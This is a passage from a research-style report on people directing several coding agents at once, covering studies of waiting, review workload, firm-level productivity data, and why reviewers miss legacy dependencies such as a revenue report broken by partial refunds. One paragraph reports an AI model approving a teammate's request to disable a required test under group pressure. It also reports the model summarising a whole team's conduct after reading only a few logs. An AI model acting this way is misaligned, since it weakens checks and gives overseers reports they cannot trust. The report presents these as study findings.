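Someone directing agents must also decide what to do while an agent is running. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, studied waits of roughly 15 seconds to several minutes. They first interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often stayed to watch for mistakes, but most found the agent's running record hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work at times, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Participants found it hard to choose between watching and doing something else because they couldn't predict how long the agent would take.

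Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the main agent. It points out decisions the agent has made that the user's instructions left open, and it suggests ideas to explore. The user can discuss these without affecting the agent's work. Sixteen employees of a large technology company each supervised one main agent, for about 15 minutes with Sidecar and about 15 minutes without it. Eight built small web applications and eight made video clips.

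The researchers logged 119 waits, with a median of 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 seconds with it. Without Sidecar, participants spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs and left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits. With Sidecar, they spent 13% of the time in other tabs and left in 7 of 63 waits. The 35% may be too high an estimate for programmers, because participants switched away much more during the video tasks, which offered little to watch except a spinner.

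With Sidecar, the median rating for drifting attention fell from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale, but mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking, and six caught unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. Participants also spent effort working out how Sidecar's suggestions related to what the agent was doing, especially when the suggestions concerned work several steps ahead.

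The study's most important idea for parallel work is that people who turn to another task while an agent is running have to monitor both. In the standard account of interruptions, someone puts down one task, takes up another and has the most difficulty on returning, when they have to remember where they were. Pu and colleagues argue that a running agent doesn't allow such a clean switch, because it may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment. Six participants described being drawn back from side tasks to check on the agent, and one of them said, "your vigilance is everywhere."

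This is an interpretation of interviews and logs, since Pu and colleagues did not measure how well people performed their side tasks. To test it directly, researchers could give people the same side task twice, once while an agent might need them and once with no agent running. If people did worse when an agent might need them, the fan-out formula would overestimate how many agents one person can supervise. The formula treats the time an agent works alone as fully available for other agents, but a director who turns to a fourth session would still be partly occupied by the other three.

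Reliable alerts should reduce this burden, because the director can stop checking and wait for a signal. The lower tracking effort with ParallelPilot is consistent with that. However, the director still has to check for problems that the alerts don't detect.

### Varying the number of agents

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have assigned people different numbers of coding agents and measured changes in their workload, how hard it was to resume a task, or how well they detected errors. In the ParallelPilot experiment, participants chose how many agents to run. Those who found the work easy might have opened more sessions, so the effect of an extra agent can't be isolated from the data.

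*TeamBench* (2026) includes a human study that comes close to an experiment on running agents in parallel. It covers 12 sessions with one person working alone, 17 with one person and two agents, and 11 with three people. Because the study compares different kinds of team, it can't show how much a third or sixth agent would add to one person's cognitive load.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) varies the number of teammates up to sixteen, but the supervisor is an AI model. In one software task, a teammate asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to approve disabling a required test. The model approved in 22% of runs when one teammate made the request and in 43–48% when four, eight or sixteen supported it. When fifteen teammates were neutral, it approved in 8% of runs, compared with 43% when those fifteen supported the request. The higher approval rate is therefore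 explained by group pressure rather than group size.

Team size did cause trouble in a different task, where the model had to check its teammates' work for misconduct. With sixteen teammates, it sometimes read only a few of their logs before reporting on the whole team. People might take the same shortcut, but an AI model's lapses are weak evidence about human attention. The comparison with neutral teammates is more useful, because an experiment on people directing agents could copy it to separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of their behavior.

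The difficulty of resuming work has also been easier to measure in agents than in their directors. *Switch-SWE* (2026) compares seven coding agents working on a task without interruption and while switching between unfinished tasks. Switching lowered the share of tasks they completed by 6 to 15 percentage points and raised the cost of running them. The agents mixed up the requirements of different tasks or lost track of their progress. This supports giving each task its own session, but the director then has to switch between sessions. Long and colleagues asked directors how disruptive switching felt, and the average rating fell from 4.50 to 2.69 with ParallelPilot. They did not measure how long directors took to understand a session again.

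The most detailed evidence on error detection comes from Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with one agent. They traced what participants did in each of the 71 cases where the agent's code contained a silent defect. Participants did checks beyond the compulsory test in 65 cases, but in 23 of these the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Participants obtained evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

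In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. The supplied example and a test with a cancelled charge might not reveal the mistake, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a developer has to consider what the code is for. Researchers could test whether detection gets worse with each added agent by planting the same defects in one, two or four parallel sessions.

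Such an experiment would have to account for participants learning to expect defects. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first solutions. One participant said they suspected a trap after seeing the results, so they checked more thoroughly. People directing agents in ordinary work seldom get feedback this quickly, particularly when the defect is in an old program that runs once a month.

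## Surveys and company records on load and review

Unlike these short experiments, surveys and company records cover months of ordinary work, in which developers receive code from colleagues and mistakes have time to surface. They show what happens to review when agents produce more code, but include little about one person running several agents.

*Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) separates two kinds of strain that much of this material mixes. The oversight burden is the effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what an AI system produces. Cognitive overload is the mental strain of evaluating, filtering and refining its suggestions. In one example, engineers asked for code to validate data and received several alternative implementations with optional settings and helper functions. The output was useful, but the engineers had to work out which version suited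 their system. Better tests would reduce the oversight burden but do little for cognitive overload, which depends more on how many options the engineer has to weigh.

The evidence for this distinction is limited. Gəruslu drew on eight sources gathered in summer 2025. Seven were blog posts and similar writing by practitioners, and only two discuss overload. The paper also proposes that oversight effort grows faster than the size and vagueness of the request, but Gəruslu offers this as a pattern from experience and did not measure it. If it holds, k in the fan-out formula (the minutes of review per minute of agent work) would rise as assignments get longer and vaguer.

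### What reviewers at one company report

Newman and colleagues ran the largest survey of reviewers so far. They studied Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work and the fourth was an intern. AI tools are widely available there. The researchers first interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they had the heaviest review loads in two large repositories. In July and August 2026, they surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code at the company, and 2,590 gave usable answers.

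Most of the findings come from fewer people than that total. The researchers split respondents between two questionnaires, and only people who had reviewed code professionally before AI-written code arrived could compare the two periods. Each of these people saw only some of the comparison questions, so the figures below come from roughly 240 to 320 people per question. On each question, the remaining respondents were neutral or saw no change.

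| Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding | Agree, or more often | Disagree, or less often |
|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted to higher-level concerns | 71% | 14% |
| I spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Authors discuss design with me less in advance | 44% | 20% |
| Review leaves me more mentally drained | 56% | 24% |
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
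| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 20% | 47% |

"Higher-level concerns" are matters such as design and intent. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because AI tools now catch many of the small errors that used to occupy them. Others had little choice because they could no longer read everything line by line. The shift is more demanding because teams now discuss less in advance. When an agent can build a prototype quickly, some teams skip the separate design conversation and judge the design and the code together in the pull request. In the shop example, the reviewer would decide whether to refund shipping charges while checking the tax calculation.

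Reviewers also get less help from a change's author. One interviewee described asking why a piece of code was there and learning that the AI had written it and the author had left it in. Another used to review a trusted colleague's work less rigorously, but now checks every pull request as carefully as an intern's because the colleague may not have looked at it closely. Someone directing an agent starts without such a reputation to rely on when reviewing its work, but does know what the agent was asked to do.

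About 27% of respondents encountered subtly incorrect code in at least half of the relevant reviews. Interviewees said such changes may pass every test and fix the intended problem, but cause harm elsewhere that only someone who knows the product would foresee. In one case, an AI-written fix solved the reported problem but would have broken the way people view their mail "like 99% of the time". The team realised this only after merging the change.

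The mail case is an integration gap by this report's definition, and the interviews suggest other possible sources of such gaps. Interviewees found AI less precise in legacy codebases, where old and new patterns coexist and an agent can't easily tell which to follow. In a repository with more than 20,000 projects, an agent may not find the project that already solved the same problem. One interviewee said that the code now changes too fast for anyone to know what depends on what. Another's team had several open pull requests that depended on each other, so no one could know what merging any of them would do. A director running parallel sessions in one repository can create the same situation alone in an afternoon.

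These are individual accounts. The survey measured how often people noticed subtle errors, so it doesn't count integration gaps that reviewers missed. The figure could also rise because people have become more suspicious of AI-written code and check it more carefully.

Interviewees and survey respondents disagreed in places. Interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and of authors who ignored their comments, but survey respondents said both had become less common. Survey respondents also reported better descriptions of changes and no overall change in how often pull requests lacked evidence of testing. Newman and colleagues suggest that people who review a lot may meet careless authors more often, and one of the two repositories they recruited from contains a lot of legacy code. The survey is the better guide to the company as a whole, but the interviews may better describe the people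 who do most of the reviewing.

### AI review and the volume of work

Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Of all 2,590 people surveyed, 82% had used AI for review themselves, and 80% of those used it at least half the time.

Newman and colleagues tested whether people who made more use of AI review, or saw more AI-generated comments, had less trouble keeping up. None of their four measures showed this. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not, probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that code reviews could fill an eight-hour day.

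The result is compatible with AI review being useful. Among people asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Total review time can still rise if the number of pull requests grows enough to outweigh the time saved on each one. Suppose AI cuts the time for each review by 20% while the number of pull requests rises by a third. Total review time goes up by about 7%. Without AI review, it would have gone up by a third, but a survey taken at one moment can't measure that difference. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so there were also few people to compare with.

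AI review adds work because someone has to decide whether each comment is right, which 28% of respondents found difficult or time-consuming at least half the time. One interviewee avoided running AI review on colleagues' changes because that would mean taking responsibility for verifying everything it said. At least half the time, 54% of respondents found that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues, and 46% worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Tests of AI reviewers provide more reliable figures than this survey for what AI misses, but the worry matters because reviewers named no helpful strategy against relying on AI too much.

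### Which strategies reviewers find helpful

The survey asked which of 14 practices, apart from AI review itself, people had used or seen used to cope with review, and which two had helped most. These seven ranked highest.

| Strategy | Used or seen used | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
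| Document unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Require a change to be ready before requesting review | 41% | 15% |
| Improve how pull requests are routed to reviewers | 26% | 12% |
| Block changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |

The two leading strategies move work from the reviewer to the author. One engineering manager asks the whole team to run a review agent before opening a pull request, then repeats the review question in another AI tool to check whether they did. The manager also wants each change to come with a plan document that explains the design and the reasons for it.

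For a director, moving work to the author mostly means moving it to the agents, since they write the code and the director is only the nearest human equivalent of an author. An agent can check its own change and write down its reasons without taking much of anyone's time. But the survey's respondents were judging a step in which a person often read the code before sending it to a colleague. Newman and colleagues recommend the step partly because it should help authors understand their own changes. That benefit disappears if the agent does all the checking and nobody reads the result until the end.

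Documentation is most obviously relevant to integration gaps. In the shop example, a note saying that finance reads the order table every night would have helped both the designer model and the director. But one interviewee found that agents interpreted documented decisions more strictly than anyone had intended, which created friction.

None of the 14 strategies involves searching for the code that depends on a change. Some of the ways reviewers limit what they review may even work against such a search: 57% had become more selective about what they look at within a pull request, and 30% had narrowed the part of the codebase they review. Concentrating on familiar code makes sense when the queue is long, but it won't reveal a downstream consumer that someone else owns.

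The ranking records what respondents believe helps, and Newman and colleagues say that it does not demonstrate effectiveness. How many respondents had encountered each practice also matters. Only 12% had encountered training or dedicated knowledge-sharing sessions, yet 10% placed them in their top two. Meetings and messages about review culture were more common, at 22%, but only 3% put them among the most helpful.

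### Fatigue, tools and parallel agents

A Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers in software and other fields, reported in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026, found that 14% had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI. Self-reported productivity fell when people used more than three AI tools.

The survey counted tools rather than agents, so that result does not establish a limit of three agents, although such a limit would be consistent with the two or three suggested by the fan-out example. A developer who runs six parallel sessions in Claude Code is using one tool, while someone who briefly uses a chatbot, a meeting summariser and a translation service, one at a time, is using three. People with many tools may also have more fragmented jobs, which could lower their productivity whatever software they use.

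*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and three business schools, used logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, to count how many agents people run in parallel. More than 10% of Codex users have three or more agents running at the same time at some point each week. Parallel work is therefore well established among a minority, though the figure does not distinguish users who run three agents for ten minutes from those who run three all week. Users are also submitting longer tasks. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. The study did not measure how tired users were or how carefully they read the results.

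### What company records show

Records of finished work avoid some of the problems of surveys about it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code submissions, calendar entries and changes to Jira issues. Jira is a task-tracking system, and an issue normally counts as resolved once its code is in use.

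Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of coding agents with a staggered difference-in-differences design. Because firms adopted agents at different times, the study can compare those that had adopted them with similar firms that hadn't yet. This helps separate the agents' effect from other changes in the same months. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and its pull requests rise from 200 to 260 a month, while those of a similar firm that hasn't yet adopted them rise from 200 to 214 over the same period. Pull requests grew by 30% at the first firm and 7% at the second, so the estimated effect of the agents is 23 percentage points. The study combines many such comparisons.

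The method assumes that the two firms would have followed similar paths if neither had adopted agents. It would give misleading results if firms adopted agents just as they started a big push to write more software. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend heavily on how long a firm takes to complete security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, and that these delays have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. That is plausible, but they could not assign adoption at random.

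Agents led to more code but little more finished work. In the August version, they raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Resolved issues rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates ruled out an increase in output of more than 12%. Earlier AI assistants, which mainly suggest code as a person types, had much smaller effects on the amount of code.

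A revision dated 14 November extended the records from March to August 2026 and somewhat changed the findings. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the revision's main figures.

| Effect of adopting coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms studied | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
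| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is just above the range given in the August version. It suggests that finished work grows by about a third as much as code does, though the exact figure is quite uncertain. The claim that agents add code but no finished work is therefore out of date.

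The remaining August review figures come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated. Adoption raised the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes by 12 percentage points, from 13% to about 25%. At a firm that received 100 pull requests a month before adoption, reviewers would have sent back 13 and accepted 87 without asking for changes. With 23% more pull requests and the higher rate of return, they would send back about 31 and accept about 92, so 23 more submissions would lead to only about five more acceptances on the first attempt.

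### Rival explanations

**Larger tasks.** Firms with agents might resolve the same number of issues while putting more work into each one. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average prediction did not change, so it is unlikely that firms started writing larger issues. It would be harder to detect whether agents delivered more polished results for the same issues.

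A longer queue could explain why pull requests wait longer, but not so easily why reviewers ask for changes nearly twice as often. Pipeline Mag reports that the average pull request did not get significantly larger, which suggests that the drafts need more repair. The article concludes that adding reviewers may address the wrong problem, and Chen and Stratton's model implies that if draft quality is the cause, relief has to come from better AI.

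That overlooks the author's role. A pull request can be poor because the agent wrote bad code or because the author submitted it without looking at it. Newman and colleagues' interviewees described plenty of unchecked submissions. One said that people now submit whatever the agent produced and expect others to check it. Requiring authors to check the code first could therefore lower the return rate even with the same agents. The firm-level averages can't separate the two causes.

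Firms may also have made their review rules stricter. A junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the employer required a senior engineer to approve all such code. Only one person on the junior engineer's project could give approval, and that person looked at the work about once a week. Review times would jump under a rule like this even if the code were no worse than before. The interview shows only that this mechanism exists at one firm out of several hundred. Comparing firms with and without such rules would help to settle how much the rules matter.

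Jellyfish's customers pay to monitor their engineering, so they may be better organised than most firms, and Jira issues are a rough measure of useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined GitHub developers and also found that the gains shrank between code and product, so one firm's approval rules can't explain the pattern. Software releases rose by about 30%, a small fraction of the rise in saved code changes. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately but total usage did not grow.

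Demirer and colleagues put a number on the human bottleneck, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra AI effort without extra human effort would be worthless, and higher values mean easier replacement. A standard production function shows what 0.25 implies. Let A be AI effort and H human effort, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight:

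output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows without limit, output approaches a ceiling 26% above where it started. The equal weights are only for illustration, and a larger weight on AI would raise the ceiling. But as long as human effort stays fixed, output always has a ceiling, much like fan-out does.

Woodruff reports a projection with the same shape from Chen and Stratton's November version. Software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. These are model results, and five years is a long time in this field. Woodruff worries that managers will see the gap and make review look faster, for instance by letting more changes through automatically. Approval times on a dashboard would then fall just as they would if reviewers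 understood the code sooner.

### Comparing the reports with the records

Agents have made review a heavier part of the job, according to both the surveys and the company records. In the November version's estimates, review labour at the Jellyfish firms rose by 43.4% while coding labour fell by 22.7%. This fits the survey responses from reviewers who say they can't keep up and that review drains them more than it used to.

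Newman and colleagues' survey and the August records differ on the size of changes. In the survey, 60% said overly large pull requests had become more common, but the records show no significant change in average size. The two sources cover different populations, and the records ended four months before the survey began. The survey question was also about changes that felt too large, and 400 lines can feel larger to someone with ten more pull requests waiting. Reviewers would also remember a few enormous changes, even if those changes barely moved the average.

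The survey and the company records also differ on thoroughness. Nearly half the survey's respondents said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted. Woodruff had earlier written that most teams respond to a large amount of code by approving it as a formality, but withdrew the claim after seeing longer reviews and more comments in the records, which suggest that the typical firm reviews code more carefully.

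The comment figures support that less strongly than they appear to. By March 2026, AI tools wrote 23.3% of review comments at the Jellyfish firms, according to Pipeline Mag. Suppose the 35% increase includes those comments and there were none before. Then for every 100 earlier comments there were now 135, of which AI wrote about 31 and human reviewers 104, so human comments per change would have risen only about 4%. Review times are inconclusive too, because GitHub records when a review was submitted, not how long the reviewer spent reading. A pull request that waits from Friday to Monday between two rounds of comments looks like a long review. For the same reason, these records can't provide a value for k.

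The November records show no significant change in bug reports per developer. This is real evidence against the fear that agents are filling products with obvious faults, and Woodruff takes it as a sign that reviewers are catching them. It is weaker evidence about integration gaps, because someone has to notice a fault and trace it to the software before reporting it. The shop's nightly program could send finance a wrong revenue figure for weeks without anyone reporting it, and a single report about it would count the same as one about a misaligned button. The study also has no data on outages, so it could miss a rise in rare but serious failures.

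Review also depends on people who know the code. Woodruff reports that reviewers were already familiar with the code in 82.8% of reviews, so it is hard to add review capacity by hiring. A director who sends agents into unfamiliar parts of a system likewise has to learn the code or find someone who knows it.

### Why these data can't give a number of agents

Neither the survey nor the Jellyfish records measure how many agents one person supervises. Newman and colleagues asked people about reviewing pull requests, most of which coworkers had written with help from AI. Besides reviewing the results, someone directing agents has to answer their questions and remember which session is doing what, so the survey probably captures only part of the load.

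Chen and Stratton compare firms before and after they adopt agents, so a firm where 100 developers each run one agent is counted the same way as a firm where ten of them run ten each. Their estimates also average over heavy and light users, which they give as a likely reason for finding smaller effects on code than some other studies. The pressure on a heavy user's reviewers could be much greater than these averages suggest.

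The missing data probably exist in separate places. Codex logs show how many agents a person had running, and repositories show which changes that person approved and which were later undone or repaired. Linking the two would show whether changes approved with five sessions open need to be undone or repaired more often than those approved with one. Researchers would have to compare each person's results across different days, since skilled people may run more agents, and account for the tendency to save difficult tasks for days with fewer agents running. They would also have to follow each change for months.

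## Why reviewers of a new component miss legacy behaviour

On the night after the merge, the shop's old revenue report adds up the full price of every order that isn't marked "refunded", as usual. This rule worked for years because the shop kept or refunded each payment in full. Now the report counts a partly refunded 90-euro order as 90 euros of revenue, although the shop kept only 60.

If 200 orders a day get a 30-euro refund, the report overstates revenue by 6,000 euros a night without crashing or logging an error. For a shop that takes 300,000 euros a day, the figure is only 2% too high, so finance could mistake it for a good day's trading until someone compares it with the bank statements.

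The director and the reviewer model approved a refund module that is correct in itself. It meets its specification and passes its tests, and the diff doesn't include the report. Several ordinary features of software work led them to approve it, and the evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

### What the diff leaves out

To find the revenue report, a reviewer would have to suspect that another program reads the order status and then search for it outside the diff. None of the studies below compared reviews with and without the dependent code, so it is unclear how often reviewers would catch such a problem if they were shown that code.

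Reviewers say they struggle with effects across files. In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, recruited mainly through 182 open-source projects. Of these, 1,327 described what they found hard about reviewing changes to several files. The researchers sorted 2,093 responses by theme. In nine, the developer reported no significant difficulty, and the rest fell into six groups.

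| Difficulty | Responses | Share of all responses | Printed as share of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the effect of a change across files | 836 | 39.9% | 37.7% |
| Tracking dependencies between files | 439 | 21.0% | 28.5% |
| Deciding which files deserve attention | 436 | 20.8% | 30.9% |
| Checking that nothing is missing | 312 | 14.9% | 21.8% |
| Limitations of the review tool | 37 | 1.8% | 2.8% |
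| Badly scoped or organised pull requests | 24 | 1.1% | 1.8% |

The printed 37.7% for effects across files matches neither the theme's share of all responses (836, or 39.9%) nor its share of reviewers if each response came from a different person (63.0%). Perhaps the researchers counted each reviewer only once on this theme, which would mean about 500 people. Effects across files are the most common difficulty by any of these counts.

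Checking that nothing is missing is the review task that most closely matches the refund failure. It includes looking for files that should have changed but didn't, which one respondent called "errors of omission". Another 427 responses to a question about better tools were requests for links to related files, including files that the change doesn't modify.

Two of the survey's main figures are weaker evidence than they appear. According to the abstract, 63.9% of respondents were concerned that alphabetical order, the default in most review tools, might make them miss bugs. That figure combines "yes" and "maybe" answers, and only about 8% answered "yes". The abstract also gives 57.6% as the share who found that alphabetical order increases context switching, but in the results section 57.6% is the share who read files in some other order. The survey is good evidence of the difficulties reviewers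 have, but it doesn't measure what they miss.

### File position and working memory

Two older experiments measured what reviewers miss. For *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, to review one small and two large code changes. The researchers had planted defects in the code, some of them delocalised, meaning that a reviewer must combine knowledge of several parts of the code to find them. Afterwards, 45 participants took a working-memory test in which they memorised letters while doing sums.

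People with higher memory scores tended to find more delocalised defects. The correlation was modest (0.24), and there was almost no correlation for other defects (−0.01). A good memory seemed necessary but not sufficient for finding many delocalised defects.

The size of the change made a bigger difference. Participants found a pair of swapped arguments in the small change in 38 of 50 reviews, or 76%. When the first large change they reviewed contained a similar mistake, they found it in 9 of 25 reviews, or 36%. Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether mental overload, haste or lower motivation caused the drop. They also varied the order in which reviewers saw the parts of a change, but the results were inconclusive.

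Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested the effect of file order more directly. Each of their 106 participants reviewed a change to five files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. About half saw the two defective files in swapped positions. In one defect, the code gave level 2 customers no discount, although the comment above it specified 10%. Of the participants who saw the file with this defect first, 61% (34 of 56) found the mistake, compared with 36% (18 of 50) of those who saw it last.

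Later papers have repeated this result as a 64% difference in likelihood, but the 64% is the drop in odds, from 34/22 to 18/32. Odds here are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't. The probability of finding the defect fell by about 41%.

The other defect was a missing "break" statement, which made the program charge the wrong shipping cost. The file's position made no significant difference to whether participants found it. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that programmers recognise a missing "break" as a familiar pattern, while finding the discount mistake requires comparing the code with its documentation. The refund failure is more like the discount mistake, because each line looks reasonable until someone compares it with code elsewhere. Reviewers may also be unaware that position affects them. Of the 106 participants, 77 said the file's position hadn't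 affected whether they found the discount mistake.

In real projects the effect of position looks much smaller. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix to that file. The share of files with hidden bugs rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. The difference in position between files with and without later fixes had an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.044, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small.

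These rates cover only the 756,814 cases in which a later pull request changed the file again, so they don't mean that more than half of all reviewed files contain bugs. A file's position is also confounded with the size of the pull request, since only a pull request with at least 30 files can have a file in thirtieth position.

Size was less clearly related to later fixes. The fix rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with twenty or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small pull request may not give reviewers enough context. This would fit the refund module, whose short diff contains nothing about revenue. But small pull requests may contain different kinds of work, so the correlation can't establish the cause.

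A file outside the diff has no position in it, so if the shop later repaired its revenue report, the method in *Does Order Matter?* would not connect the repair to the refund pull request. The experiments show that reviewers often miss defects even in code on their screen, and that a good memory helps when they have to combine several parts. Reviewers can't remember code they have never read, so defects that involve it are presumably even harder to find.

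### One plan with one omission

The director mentioned only the refund module in the request. The designer left the revenue report out of the plan, and the implementer and reviewer both worked from that plan, so no later step required anyone to look for the report.

There is only indirect evidence that the wording of a request steers people and agents away from old code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the history and problems of code review, reports that reviewers often don't know why a change was made or how the surrounding software behaves. A request that names only the new component explains neither. Researchers could test the effect of wording by asking some agents to "add a partial-refund module" and others to "make partial refunds work throughout the shop", then counting how many in each group find the report.

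The main problem with relying on a shared specification is that the implementer and reviewer can repeat the designer's omissions. Suppose each of the three would overlook the report 40% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all three would overlook it 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the implementer and reviewer treat the designer's list of affected code as complete, all three overlook it whenever the designer does, which is 40% of the time. Tests that the implementer writes from the plan have the same gap.

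Agents may also make the same mistake because they resemble one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an early trial in which 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them named their branch "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic expects agents with the same model and similar information to share bad decisions too. Choosing a branch name is very different from overlooking a dependency, so applying this to code review is an inference.

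A reviewer working from a shared plan can still catch the omission. GitHub's critic caught the NodeBB mismatch by comparing the change with unedited files. The refund reviewer could have done the same, but only by checking the plan itself instead of using it as the standard for checking everything else.

### Tests that use stand-ins

Programmers often test a component with mocks, which are simplified replacements for the systems around it. The refund tests need a mock of the payment provider so that running them doesn't move real money. They might also use a mock of the order table, and that mock would accept the status "partly refunded" without checking it. Hora and Robbes (2026) explain in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* that a test with a mock is informative only if the mock behaves like the real system, which can stop being true as the real code changes.

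Hora and Robbes examined more than 1.2 million commits made in 2025 in 2,168 repositories that contained instructions for coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives these figures as shares of all commits. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, so they added mocks in about 8% of all their commits, compared with about 3% for other commits.

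The study counted mocks but didn't check whether they hid any faults. Kagawa, a developer, describes an example of this in *Design Integration Checkpoints Before Letting LLMs Code*. Each layer of a chatbot passed its tests, but the answers were subtly wrong in real use. The causes included leftover mocks, duplicated logic and fallback code that always returned some answer.

The tests in the refund example missed the error mainly because they covered only the refund module. The revenue report reads the order table hours later, and the refund module never calls it. Mocks matter less here because they usually replace systems that a component calls, such as the payment provider. Even tests that used the real order table wouldn't expose the error unless one also ran the report and checked its total.

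### The unwritten rule

The report relies on a condition in its code that counts any order not marked "refunded" at full price. Nobody documented this rule elsewhere because, when the programmer built the report, every order was either refunded or paid in full. Adding a status to the order table triggers no warning, and the condition looks sensible to anyone who opens the report.

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 19% of respondents chose documenting unwritten knowledge as one of the two most helpful ways of coping with review. This is some evidence that missing documentation is a common problem, but the answers are opinions about review in general and don't show how many integration gaps come from undocumented rules.

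Writing the rule down would help only if someone read it and compared it with the change. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, the correct discount was in a comment directly above the faulty code, and 54 of the 106 reviewers still missed the mistake. A note about the revenue report would probably be in another file, and perhaps in another department's documents.

### Accepting a summary

After a day of supervising several sessions, the director may read the agent's summary more closely than its code. For the refund work, the agent might accurately report that the change adds partial refunds and a new order status, and that all tests pass.

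Such accuracy seems to be typical. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and people and found that both groups' descriptions matched their code well, with the agents' matching slightly better. But a summary can describe every edit correctly and still omit the effects on a program the agent never considered. The study compared descriptions with edits, so it can't show how often they omitted such effects.

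Automation complacency makes it plausible that a busy director would accept the summary. There is weaker evidence that tiredness makes reviewers miss delocalised defects in particular. Baum and colleagues' participants spent an average of 30 minutes on their first large review and 21 on their second. The average number of defects they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0, but the average number of delocalised defects they found stayed at about 0.7. They found so few of these that a decline could easily have gone undetected. A well-rested director might also have approved the refund module, since neither the summary nor the diff gave any reason to think about revenue.

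### Gaps between simultaneous changes

Parallel sessions can also create gaps between two new changes, as in the earlier example of the renamed shipping function.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that stores prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, a temporary copy that makes repeated lookups faster, and changes the existing update function so that a new price clears the old one from the cache. Meanwhile, a second agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. Git merges the two changes without a conflict. A customer then looks up a product that costs 100, and the cache stores that price. When the shop uses the new function to cut the price to 80, the next lookup still returns 100.

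*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes two levels of conflict deeper than the textual conflicts that git detects. In a build conflict, the edits merge but the result fails to compile or pass an automatic code check. In a semantic conflict, such as the stale price, the code merges and compiles but the two changes rely on contradictory assumptions.

*RefFilter* (2025), a paper on detecting semantic conflicts, defines interference between two changes by comparing four versions of a program: the original, two with one change each, and one with both. The changes interfere if the merged version fails to preserve behaviour that either change established or that both left unchanged. A lookup after the price cut returns 80 in the version with only bulk updates but 100 in the merged version, so the changes interfere.

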